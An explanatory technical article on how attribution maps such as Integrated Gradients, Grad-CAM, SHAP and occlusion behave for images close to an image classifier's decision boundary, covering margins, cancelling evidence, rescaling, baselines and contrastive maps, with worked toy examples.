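# Attribution maps for images near an image classifier's decision boundary

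## What is an attribution map, and when is an image close to the decision boundary?

An attribution map shows how much each part of an image counts for or against the output of an image classifier, a program that sorts images into classes such as "cat" and "dog". The map has the same layout as the image, with a number for every pixel or region. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) uses a scale from −1 to 1, where positive numbers mark evidence for the class and negative numbers mark evidence against it. Software then displays the numbers as colours over the photograph, and the maps are also called heatmaps or saliency maps. Researchers have used attribution maps to locate tumours in breast X-rays and to find biases in object recognition models.

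An attribution map is easiest to read when the classifier clearly favours one class and the colour falls on the object. Many images do not meet these conditions, and an image may be so close to the decision boundary that a slightly different photograph of the same scene would get another label. Its map is then often a patchwork of regions that count for and against a class. Reading such a map requires some knowledge of what the classifier computes and how the mapping method uses it.

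### From pixels to a decision

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of more than 150,000 numbers (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022, *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*). A classifier, now usually a neural network, passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic and returns one number per class, called the class score or logit. This score can take any value and means little without the other classes' scores for comparison.

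A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the scores are 3.0 for cat, 2.9 for dog and 1.0 for fox. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 49, 44 and 7 per cent. The ratio between any two of these probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would not change the probabilities. A system that detects a single finding, such as a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, has only one score, which the sigmoid function $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns into a probability. Outputs of either kind have the form of probabilities, but they may not match how often the classifier is right. If they do match, so that outputs of 0.7 are right 70 per cent of the time, the classifier is called calibrated.

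The last step is to turn the output into a decision. With several classes, the system normally reports the one with the highest score. With a single finding, it reports the finding if the output is above a decision threshold. The threshold need not be 0.5. A hospital that would rather re-examine many healthy patients than miss a sick one might set it at 0.2. An X-ray at 0.22 would then be close to the threshold, while one at 0.5 would not.

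An image's margin is the gap between its two highest class scores or, for a yes-or-no output, between the score and its threshold. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision changes, and a borderline image is one with a small margin. No single cutoff for "small" works for every network, because the scale of the scores differs between networks. The size of the edit needed to move an image across the boundary depends on both the margin and how steeply the scores change with the pixels, so the margin alone does not measure distance in pixels.

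Low confidence and misclassification are both commonly confused with closeness to the decision boundary. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* has a photograph illustrating each. A network with 1,000 classes labelled an obvious dog "greyhound" with a probability of only 35 per cent. The runner-up may have had 34 per cent, which would make the decision close, or the remaining 65 per cent may have been spread thinly over hundreds of classes. The same network labelled an octopus "eel" at 70 per cent. This decision was wrong but not a near-tie, because no other class can have had more than 30 per cent.

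### What the standard methods compute

All the usual methods start from a choice of output to explain, most often the score of one class.

The input gradient is the simplest attribution map. For each pixel, it gives the slope of the score, which is how fast the score would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. The slope can be positive or negative, but the classic saliency map, as *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) defines it, shows only the absolute value, so it doesn't distinguish support from opposition. The gradient can also miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the toy network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although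 $x$ alone raised the output.

Integrated Gradients, the method which Sundararajan and colleagues propose instead, measures contributions against a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of evidence. For images this is often a black picture. The method follows a straight line from the baseline $b$ to the image $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in the pixel:

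$$a_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\, dt$$

Here $a_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$, and $g_i(t)$ is the slope of the output $F$ for that pixel at the point a fraction $t$ of the way from $b$ to $x$. In the toy network, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying that by the change in $x$, which is 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the attributions of all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(b)$, a property called completeness. In practice a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The attributions depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black gets zero, whatever its role in the picture. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs,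 both equal to 1. Each input gets half the credit if the baseline is (0, 0), but the second gets all of it if the baseline is (1, 0), and both answers are correct for their baseline.

Grad-CAM produces a coarser map. The late layers of a convolutional network, the standard design for images, hold small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) take the gradient of a class score, before softmax, with respect to each grid and average it over all positions to get the grid's weight. They then add up the weighted grids and set every negative value to zero. For the networks in the paper, the resulting map has 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches to the size of the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they probably belong to other classes in the picture, so the map shows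 where support for a class lies but not what counts against it.

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. It slides a patch (a solid grey square in the original version) over the image and records how much the output changes at each position. A region gets a positive value if covering it lowers the class score, because the region supported the class, while a region that raises the score when covered was evidence against the class.

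LIME and SHAP also hide parts of the image, but many parts at once. LIME divides the image into superpixels, which are small groups of neighbouring pixels, hides random selections of them, and runs the classifier on each masked copy. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each superpixel's attribution is its coefficient in that formula. SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It starts with a fully hidden image and reveals the regions one by one. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that region is revealed, over all possible orders. The number of combinations doubles with each extra region, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. The common KernelSHAP version therefore samples masks and fits a linear formula much as LIME does,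 but with weights that lead to Shapley values and a constraint that makes the contributions add up.

Sarpong and Commey also list which methods satisfy completeness. The last column below follows their list.

| Method | What the number means | Signed? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Slope of the score at this image | Yes, unless shown as absolute value | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Share of the change in score from baseline to image | Yes | Yes |
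| Grad-CAM | Support for the class, on a coarse grid | No, negatives become zero | No |
| Occlusion | Drop in score when a patch covers the region | Yes | No |
| LIME | Weight in a linear formula fitted to masked copies | Yes | Under conditions |
| SHAP (exact or KernelSHAP) | Average change in score when the region appears | Yes | Yes |

Completeness constrains only the sum of a map's values, so large positive and negative values can cancel, and a complete map can still be wrong. In the greyhound photograph, the dog sits with a book, and Grad-CAM highlighted only the book. *Saliency Maps* concedes that there is no true explanation to compare this map with, so it is unclear whether the network relied on the book or the method was wrong. As substitutes for correctness, researchers test faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the output depends on, and stability, which is how little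 the map changes when the image, the training run or the method's settings change slightly.

### Why a margin can be small

Nearly equal scores can come about in three ways, and the margin is the same number in each.

The image may support two labels. Selvaraju and colleagues demonstrate Grad-CAM on a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. A classifier that must return one label has good evidence for either, and a sharper photograph would not help. A single object of uncertain identity can also support two labels, such as a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) lists these as separate sources of human doubt, distinguishing images that legitimately belong to several categories from images vague enough to allow several readings.

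An image can also be close to the boundary because the evidence for its label is missing or degraded. Pavlovic and colleagues mention occlusion and noise, and blur and low resolution have the same effect. For example, when a photograph of a deer at the edge of a wood is shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the antlers disappear, and the brown four-legged shape that remains fits a horse almost as well. The image still has one correct label, and a better photograph would make it clear.

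The remaining possibility is that the model has not learned such images. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) took networks trained on ten everyday classes and tested them on pictures from outside the usual range of those classes, such as zebras, for which the expected answer was "horse". Average accuracy was 83.5 per cent on ordinary pictures and 49.4 per cent on the unusual ones. Such a network could plausibly give a zebra similar scores for two classes, but the drop in accuracy does not prove that the margins were small. Average cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct class shrinks, rose from 0.7 to 2.9. A network that spread its probability evenly over the ten classes would score only 2.3, so on many of these pictures the correct class must have received almost no probability. Unfamiliar images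 can therefore lead to confident mistakes as well as borderline classifications.

Researchers call doubt "data uncertainty" when it comes from the image itself and "model uncertainty" when it comes from too little learning. The dog with the cat and the shrunken deer are examples of data uncertainty, and the zebra is an example of model uncertainty. Training on more pictures of zebras would help the classifier with zebras but not with the photograph of two animals.

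### Borderline images and ambiguous images

An image is ambiguous if informed people would label it differently or if it supports more than one label. Ambiguity is often confused with a small margin, which is a property of the model rather than of the image and its labels. The distinction matters for attribution maps because they describe the model's output. Whether a map is patchwork or clean therefore does not show how hard people would find the image.

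Comparing the two properties requires labels from many people for each image. Peterson and colleagues collected them for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes. In their dataset, CIFAR-10H, 2,571 participants made 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image, by clicking one of the ten class names. The researchers chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people disagree, so the disagreement comes from lost detail as well as real overlap between classes.

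Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared these judgments with the outputs of eight networks. They did the same for FER+, a set of small greyscale faces for which up to ten people each chose one of eight expressions. On 50.4 per cent of the CIFAR-10H images and 33.5 per cent of the FER+ test faces, people disagreed while all eight networks returned the same label. The reverse was much rarer. People were unanimous and the networks were not on 186 faces (5.2 per cent) and, by subtraction, on about 2.6 per cent of the CIFAR-10H images.

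The figure of 50.4 per cent makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because Singh and Pakrashi count an image as split if even one vote differs from the rest. If 51 people each misclicked on one image in a hundred, about 40 per cent of perfectly clear images would count as split. An earlier analysis of the same votes, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), gives more than 80 per cent of the images a label-uncertainty score below 0.1, which suggests that most of the disagreement is slight. Agreement among the eight networks doesn't show that an image is far from the decision boundary either, since all eight could return "deer" at 51 per cent.

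Singh and Pakrashi's second comparison avoids both problems. They ranked the images by how much people disagreed about them and again by how uncertain the networks' probabilities were, then measured how well the rankings matched. Single networks scored between 0.24 and 0.55, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Images that divide people therefore tend to get less decisive outputs, but the relationship is loose, with many exceptions in both directions.

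Training is probably part of the reason. A classifier normally learns from one label per image, and the training penalty keeps falling as the probability it gives that label approaches 1, even when people would disagree about the image. Peterson and colleagues found that networks trained instead on the full spread of human votes for each image matched human uncertainty more closely and were much less confident when they were wrong.

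It does matter whether the labels record people's uncertainty or a classifier's. Pavlovic and colleagues had people re-label ordinary handwritten digits and artificial ones, which a program had made by blending two digits and labelled using a classifier. The most common human answer differed from the original label for about 3 per cent of the ordinary digits and about 33 per cent of the blended ones. Some of that gap arises because the program drew each label at random according to the classifier's probabilities. Even if people and the classifier agreed completely that a digit was 50:50, its label would differ from the most common human answer half the time. The random draw less easily explains the training results, in which networks reproduced human uncertainty when trained on the human votes but not when trained on the classifier's labels.

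## Why does the map look mixed when the evidence nearly balances?

The values in a complete attribution map add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline. Suppose the output is the margin between the cat and dog scores, and this margin is zero for the baseline. The values then add up to the image's margin, which is close to zero for a borderline image. The sum can be near zero because large positive and negative values cancel, or because all the values are small.

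Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Signed Evidence Flow*, turn this observation into a measure. Their data are tables of medical, financial and other records, but the algebra applies equally to regions of a picture. They add up all the positive contributions to get the support $S^+$, and all the negative ones, without their minus signs, to get the opposition $S^-$. Support minus opposition is the margin, and support plus opposition is the total amount of evidence. Conflict is the share of the total that cancels:

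$$C = \frac{2\min(S^+, S^-)}{S^+ + S^-} = 1 - \frac{|S^+ - S^-|}{S^+ + S^-}$$

Conflict is 0 if all contributions have the same sign and 1 if support and opposition are equal. For a given total, conflict rises as the margin shrinks, which is why maps of borderline images tend to look mixed. But Opoku and Banahene prove that a given margin is compatible with any total at least as large as the margin. A margin of 0.2 could come from a support of 1.6 and an opposition of 1.4, for a conflict of 0.93. It could also come from a support of 0.2 and no opposition, for a conflict of 0 and a map that is faint but not mixed.

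*Flexible Visual Recognition by Evidential Modeling of Confusion and Ignorance* (2023) makes a similar distinction for the total evidence in an image. A husky causes confusion in a network trained to recognize dogs and wolves, because much of the evidence fits both classes. An image from an unknown class causes ignorance, because there is little evidence for any class. Large cancelling contributions loosely resemble confusion, and uniformly small ones loosely resemble ignorance. But if the husky's coat supports dog and wolf equally, its contributions to the two scores cancel within the coat, and a map of the margin gives the coat a value near zero.

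The cancellation argument depends on completeness, so it holds for Integrated Gradients and SHAP but not for occlusion or plain gradients. Suppose one visible ear is enough for a high cat score. Covering only one ear then leaves the score unchanged, so occlusion gives both ears a value of zero even though the score depends on them. The values in an occlusion map therefore need not add up to the margin, whether or not the image is borderline.

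### A cat, a dog and four regions

The evidence for two classes can lie in different parts of the same object. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) shows maps of a photograph of a domed building, one for each of the five classes the network ranked highest. The map for "dome" highlights the building's round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlights its flat lower part.

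The table below shows a constructed example of the same situation. A network whose only classes are cat and dog classifies two photographs. Both class scores are zero for the baseline. The first photograph shows an animal with a cat's ears and a dog-like muzzle, and the second shows an obvious cat.

| Region | Borderline: cat | Borderline: dog | Difference | Clear cat: cat | Clear cat: dog | Difference |
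|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 2.0 | 0.4 | +1.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | +1.6 |
| Muzzle | 0.5 | 1.9 | −1.4 | 1.8 | 0.3 | +1.5 |
| Coat | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum (class score or margin) | 4.0 | 3.8 | +0.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 | +3.1 |
| Total size of the differences | | | 3.0 | | | 3.1 |
| Probability of cat | | | 0.55 | | | 0.96 |

The total size of the differences is almost the same for the two photographs, at 3.0 and 3.1. The probabilities of 0.55 and 0.96 differ because the muzzle counts against cat in one photograph and for it in the other. A probability near one half therefore does not mean that there was little evidence.

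The table also shows how easily each decision could change. Opoku and Banahene define the flip margin as the amount of evidence that would have to move from the winning side to the losing side to produce a tie. This is half the gap between support and opposition, or 0.1 for the borderline animal and 1.55 for the clear cat. A shadow that reduced the ears' contribution to the borderline cat score from 2.0 to 1.8 would produce a tie. In the clear photograph, the probability of cat would still be 0.82 if the difference for the ears dropped to zero.

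The coat adds 1.5 to each class score and the background adds nothing to either, so both have a difference of zero and a map of the margin leaves both blank. Separate maps for cat and dog would distinguish them. For Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues show that subtracting one class's map from the other's gives exactly the map of the margin.

How mixed a map looks also depends on how finely it divides the image. If software added the values for ears and muzzle into one value for the head, the borderline photograph would have a single coloured region with a value of +0.2, and its conflict would drop from 0.93 to 0. Merging regions can never increase the total magnitude, because opposite signs cancel inside the merged region. A map with a value for every pixel may therefore look much more mixed than the same values added up over a coarse grid. Opoku and Banahene point out that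 different attribution rules can also split the same margin into different contributions, so they advise reporting conflict together with the rule that produced it.

### Why the map is not a second opinion on the score

For one family of networks, the link between map and score is an exact identity. Zhou and colleagues study networks in which only two steps follow the last convolutional layer. The first step, global average pooling, replaces each feature map by its average over all positions. The second, a linear head, multiplies each average by a weight for the class, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. If $A_k(u,v)$ is the value of feature map $k$ at cell $(u,v)$ and the grid has $N$ cells, the score of class $c$ is

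$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{kc}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v} A_k(u,v)$$

Their class activation map applies the same weights at each cell and leaves out the averaging:

$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc}\,A_k(u,v)$$

Adding up the map over all cells and changing the order of the two sums gives

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = N\,(s_c - b_c)$$

The values in the map sum to the number of cells times the difference between the class score and its bias. Zhou and colleagues pool by adding instead of averaging and set the bias to zero, so their map sums to the class score. The form with the cell count and the bias appears in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* by Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026).

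The identity also means that the average cell value is the score minus the bias. If the four regions in the table were the cells of a two-by-two grid and the biases were zero, the cat map of the borderline animal would contain the values 8, 2, 6 and 0, which average 4.0, the cat score. The dog map would contain 1.6, 7.6, 6 and 0, which average 3.8. The first cell is 6.4 higher in the cat map and the second is 5.6 higher in the dog map, but the averages differ only by the margin of 0.2.

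The map thus rearranges the evidence in the score, using the same feature maps and weights, so it cannot independently confirm the score. If the network responds to a fur cushion as it would to a cat's coat, the cat score rises and the cells over the cushion get high values for the same reason. A strongly coloured map is then no additional evidence for a cat. The map does show where the evidence is, which the score does not, so a person can see that the colour falls on a cushion.

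Grad-CAM gives the same picture for these networks. Selvaraju and colleagues prove that its weights equal those of the class activation map up to a constant factor, which disappears when software rescales the map for display. The Grad-CAM map initially adds up to the class score minus the bias. Grad-CAM then sets the negative values to zero, which can raise the sum but never lower it, so the displayed map may overstate the evidence for the class.

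The identity does not apply to many older networks, because they have further layers between the feature maps and the scores. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers to obtain their maps, and classification error rose from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent for VGGnet and from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent for AlexNet. Grad-CAM works without such changes, but for unmodified networks its weights are a linear approximation of the later layers, and the sum of its map need not match the score.

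Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy completeness in any network, meaning that a map's attributions sum to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the image and the baseline. Both methods also run the classifier on altered copies of the image, so the pattern in the map can reflect how the network behaves on other inputs, even though the sum depends only on those two outputs.

### What rescaling and missing minus signs hide

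Software usually divides each map by its own largest value before choosing colours. The next table shows the margin maps of four images after this division, and then after either removing the negative values or taking absolute values. Each pair of numbers gives the values for the ears and the muzzle, and all other regions are zero.

| Image | Contributions | Margin | Rescaled | Negatives removed | Absolute values |
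|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large contributions that cancel | +1.6, −1.4 | 0.2 | +1.00, −0.88 | 1.00, 0 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| Small contributions that cancel | +0.16, −0.14 | 0.02 | +1.00, −0.88 | 1.00, 0 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| Small contributions that agree | +0.1, +0.1 | 0.2 | +1.00, +1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Clear cat | +1.6, +1.5 | 3.1 | +1.00, +0.94 | 1.00, 0.94 | 1.00, 0.94 |

The first two images have very different amounts of evidence but identical maps after rescaling. The third is borderline because it has hardly any evidence, yet its rescaled map looks like that of the clear cat. Using one colour scale for all maps from the same network would distinguish the four cases, as would printing the total size of the contributions next to each map.

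The brightness of a map reveals little about the probability of its class, as an experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues shows. They altered the photograph of the boxer dog and the tiger cat almost invisibly, until the network classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of tiger cat fell to 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, but the Grad-CAM map for tiger cat still highlighted the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as a strength of the method, because it can locate the animal even when the network has been fooled. But someone who saw only the map could not tell that the network had given tiger cat almost no probability. Rescaling may not fully explain this, because the cat score itself may have remained high. The probabilities imply only that the airliner score was about 37 units higher.

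The peak of a map before rescaling may well be informative. Selvaraju and colleagues also drew maps for the five classes that a network ranked highest in each image, and rejected any class whose map peaked below a threshold. A method scored a hit if the peak fell on an object of the right class, or if the rejected class was absent from the image. Grad-CAM scored 70.58 per cent and an older method called c-MWP scored 60.30 per cent. These combined figures do not show how much the rejections contributed, but rejection would have been impossible with rescaled maps, because every peak would be 1.

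Standard localisation tests, which check whether a map shows where the object is, do not detect this loss. Selvaraju and colleagues draw a box around the largest connected area with values above 15 per cent of the map's maximum, and Zhou and colleagues use 20 per cent. A faint map with the same pattern as a strong one therefore gets the same box.

Another common rescaling method stretches each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This can shift the colour that stands for "no contribution". For the borderline animal, the coat and the background land at 0.47, near the middle of the scale, while for the clear cat they stay at 0. The borderline photograph then seems to have moderate evidence everywhere, although the background contributes nothing.

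### How the opposing evidence disappears

Grad-CAM removes negative values because keeping them makes it worse at locating objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues left them in, the localisation error on the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rose from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent. Values that belong to other classes interfere with locating an object, but in a borderline image they may be the reason the decision is close. Without them, the map can look as one-sided as that of a clear case. This loss has little effect on the localisation results because, as Selvaraju and colleagues note, most ImageNet images contain only one class.

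Some software also discards opposing evidence at an earlier step. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) reports that some programs labelled "Grad-CAM" use only the positive gradients to calculate the feature maps' weights. Suppose the supporting patterns in one cell contribute 3 and the opposing patterns contribute −2. Ordinary Grad-CAM gives the cell a value of 1. If all the gradients for the opposing patterns are negative, the variant gives it a value of 3, which doesn't reflect the conflict within the cell.

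The later method Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients by design. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) tested a version that also included negative gradients on 2,510 photographs and found that it performed worse than Grad-CAM. This result supports excluding negative gradients for the measures in that test, but it does not show that they are irrelevant to a close decision.

Taking absolute values keeps the opposing evidence but makes it look like support. In the table above, this makes the borderline animal with large contributions (1.00 and 0.88) nearly indistinguishable from the clear cat (1.00 and 0.94). *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) compared signed and absolute versions of the same attributions and found clear differences in the regions that stood out, especially for small images. Both versions are common,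 so a reader needs to know which one a map shows.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output one layer at a time, can weaken a borderline map before anyone chooses the colours. At each step, it divides a neuron's relevance (its share of the output) among that neuron's inputs in proportion to their contributions. This means dividing each contribution by the sum of them all, which is close to zero when the contributions nearly cancel. A common version adds a constant $\varepsilon$ to that sum. According to Nielsen and colleagues, the constant absorbs some of the relevance when contributions are weak or contradictory.

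In a single step with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a value chosen to make the effect visible, the borderline animal's ears get $1.6 \times 0.2/0.4 = +0.8$ and its muzzle gets $-1.4 \times 0.2/0.4 = -0.7$, half of their original contributions. The contributions of the clear cat's ears and muzzle shrink by only about 6 per cent, because the divisor changes from 3.1 to 3.3. The constant therefore makes the borderline map fainter, although the borderline photograph contains almost as much evidence as the clear one.

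Other methods keep the opposing evidence or can recover it. Occlusion maps keep their negative values, and Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that the regions with these values may contain other classes that confuse the network. They also offer a version of Grad-CAM that reverses the sign of every gradient. It highlights the regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class, which ordinary Grad-CAM sets to zero. Together the two maps contain all the signed values, if both use the same scale. If software rescales each map separately, a peak opposing value of 0.05 looks as strong as one of 1.4.

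### When a borderline image has a one-sided map

So far the baseline has been neutral, with a margin of zero. In general, the contributions add up to the distance between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, while the decision depends on the distance between the output for the image and the threshold. These two distances are often very different.

Take a system that looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays and reports one if the probability is above 0.3. On the logit scale, this threshold is at −0.85. Suppose that the baseline has a logit of −3, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.05. For an X-ray exactly at the threshold, the contributions add up to

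$$-0.85 - (-3) = +2.15$$

The map could have values of +1.5 at the edge of the lung and +0.65 just outside it, with no negative values. A reader would see clear evidence for a collapsed lung, even though the image is close to the decision boundary. The map's values would sum to +2.10 for an X-ray with a probability of 0.29 and to +2.20 for one with a probability of 0.31. The two maps could look the same, but the system would report a finding only for the second X-ray.

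The usual advice on baselines makes this situation likely. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions can be read as shares of the output. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) also describes the baseline as an uninformative input with a near-zero score. In a classifier with a thousand classes, a baseline with a probability near zero for both leading classes does not favour either of them much. But if the classifier detects a single finding, a probability near zero is a confident "no", far below a threshold of 0.3. If the score is a logit instead, zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

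A choice between two classes can have the same problem. If the baseline is a black image that scores 0.5 for cat and 1.7 for dog, its margin (cat minus dog) is −1.2. The contributions for a photograph on which cat and dog are tied then add up to +1.2, so the map leans towards cat. In networks with a linear head, unequal biases have the same effect on the difference between two class activation maps, because each bias is part of the class score but isn't assigned to any part of the picture.

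Opoku and Banahene correct for the mismatch by adding one more contribution, equal to the baseline's output minus the threshold. In the X-ray example, this contribution is −3 − (−0.85) = −2.15, which brings the sum to zero. With this term, conflict again measures how closely balanced the decision is. The term has no location in the image, so a display would have to print it next to the map.

In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) argue that the baseline should instead lie on the decision boundary, so that every contribution is measured from the threshold the system's user has chosen. For a network with one layer, their procedure sets each input to a given percentile of its usual values, counting from the opposite end for inputs that lower the output. It then varies the percentile until the output reaches the threshold. With this baseline, the contributions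 for a borderline case must add up to almost zero, so its map is again either mixed or faint.

The evidence that this baseline improves explanations is limited. Izzo and colleagues tested it on 100 artificial datasets with five inputs each and one set of credit card records with 23 inputs, with the threshold set at 0.5. As they replaced inputs with their baseline values, the size of the logit fell steadily to zero only with the new baseline. It ends at zero by design, because an input made entirely of the new baseline's values lies on the threshold, where the logit is zero. They also removed the inputs that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured the loss of performance. The new baseline did best on the credit records, but on the artificial data it did slightly worse than averaging over baselines drawn from the data.

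Applying the idea to images is harder. The computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers, and image classifiers have many. Even unlimited computing power would not identify a single image to choose, because a blend of a cat and a dog, a heavily blurred cat and a pattern of noise can all lie exactly on the boundary, and each could give a different map with the same sum.

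## Should the map explain one class, or one class against its rival?

A map of the cat score shows which regions of the image are evidence for a cat. When cat and dog are almost tied, the reader usually wants to know why the classifier scored one higher than the other. A contrastive map shows this by giving each region's contribution to the difference between the two scores.

### Why the two leading classes get similar maps

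In the cat and dog table, separate maps of the borderline animal's cat and dog scores would both colour the coat strongly, although the coat doesn't help distinguish the two classes. Classes that compete for first place often look alike, so they tend to share a lot of such evidence.

In *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), Wang and Wang describe a seabird that a network classified as a northern fulmar with a probability of 0.731 and as a black-footed albatross with 0.221. Grad-CAM highlighted the bird for both species. They then kept the negative values that Grad-CAM normally removes, and blurred the regions where the albatross map was negative. If those regions had favoured the fulmar, blurring them should have raised the albatross probability, but it fell below 0.05. Blurring regions chosen with a contrastive map raised it to 0.835.

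In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested how often attribution maps for an image's two most probable classes are similar. For each photograph, they drew a map for each class and compared the highest-valued 5 per cent of pixels. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below one half. Among four networks trained on ImageNet, Grad-CAM passed on DenseNet but failed on ConvNeXt, ResNet and VGG. Three variants of Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and ScoreCAM) passed on two or three networks each.

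The result also depended on which layer the methods took their feature maps from. On DenseNet, Grad-CAM passed when it used the last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 feature maps were active for a typical class. It failed when it used the normalisation layer just before the classifier's final steps, where nearly all feature maps were active.

A large overlap is not necessarily an error. If the cat and dog scores both depend on the same fur, faithful maps of the two scores must both highlight it. A method that fails the test produces maps that do little to explain the choice between the classes, but they may still describe each score correctly. The test used only correctly classified photographs and did not select for close decisions, so the runner-up class may often have had a probability near zero.

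### Parts of a score that cannot affect the decision

Shared evidence can also be arbitrary. Softmax probabilities stay the same when the same number is added to every score, even if that number differs from image to image. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the pixels to every score can therefore change the scores' gradients in any way at all without changing the probabilities. Suppose a second network matched the one in the cat and dog table, except that the background added 5 to both scores. It would make the same decisions with the same probabilities, but the background would dominate both maps. The difference between the two maps would still be zero in the background.

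*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows this with a network altered so that all its scores depended strongly on one corner of the last grid of features. Grad-CAM maps of the scores changed radically, but the probabilities and the maps calculated from them did not.

That network was altered on purpose, and it is less clear how much arbitrary shared evidence ordinary training produces. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that training does not push a network to relate such a common shift to anything in the image. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks show recognisable structure, and *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* leaves open why.

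### The gradient of a probability is a contrast

One way to remove the common part is to explain the probability instead of the score. The logarithm of the softmax probability of class $t$ is

$$\ln p_t = s_t - \ln \sum_j e^{s_j}$$

Let $\nabla$ stand for the gradient with respect to the pixels. Differentiating the last term gives an average of all the score gradients, weighted by the probabilities:

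$$\nabla \ln p_t = \nabla s_t - \sum_j p_j \nabla s_j$$

The gradient of $p_t$ itself is $p_t$ times this expression. The sum includes class $t$, and moving that term next to $\nabla s_t$ gives

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\left[\nabla s_t - \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{p_j}{1-p_t}\,\nabla s_j\right]$$

The term in brackets is the gradient of the class's own score minus a weighted average of its rivals' gradients. Each rival's weight is its share of the probability not assigned to class $t$. Because the weights add up to 1, any term common to all the scores cancels. With the first section's probabilities of 49, 44 and 7 per cent for cat, dog and fox, a map for cat subtracts 87 per cent of the dog gradient and 13 per cent of the fox gradient.

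The factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ changes the size of the gradient but not its direction. It peaks at 0.25 when the probability $p_t$ is 0.5 and falls to about 0.01 when $p_t$ is 0.99. Small edits barely change the probability when the classifier is confident, but they change it strongly near a tie between two classes, so the gradient there is informative about which small edits would tip the decision. It is less informative about large edits, such as removing a whole ear, because the slopes may change as the edit grows. Rescaling each map to its own maximum removes the effect of $p_t(1-p_t)$.

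Users can easily explain the wrong output by accident. Wang and Wang point out that classifiers written in PyTorch, a common programming library, usually return scores without applying softmax. Standard attribution tools therefore explain a score, even when they use a method designed for probabilities.

### A test on birds

Wang and Wang call the expression in the bracket the weighted contrast and compare it with two simpler versions. The mean contrast subtracts the plain average of all the other classes, and the max contrast subtracts only the highest-scoring rival.

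The first experiment in "Why Not Other Classes?" used ImageNet photographs and nine networks. It moved each pixel very slightly up or down, according to the sign of a gradient, and measured the effect on the correct class. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated the experiment and got similar results. Following the ordinary gradient or the mean contrast raised the class's score, while following the max or weighted contrast raised its probability and the network's accuracy. An edit that raises the cat score may not raise the cat probability, because it may raise the dog score just as much.

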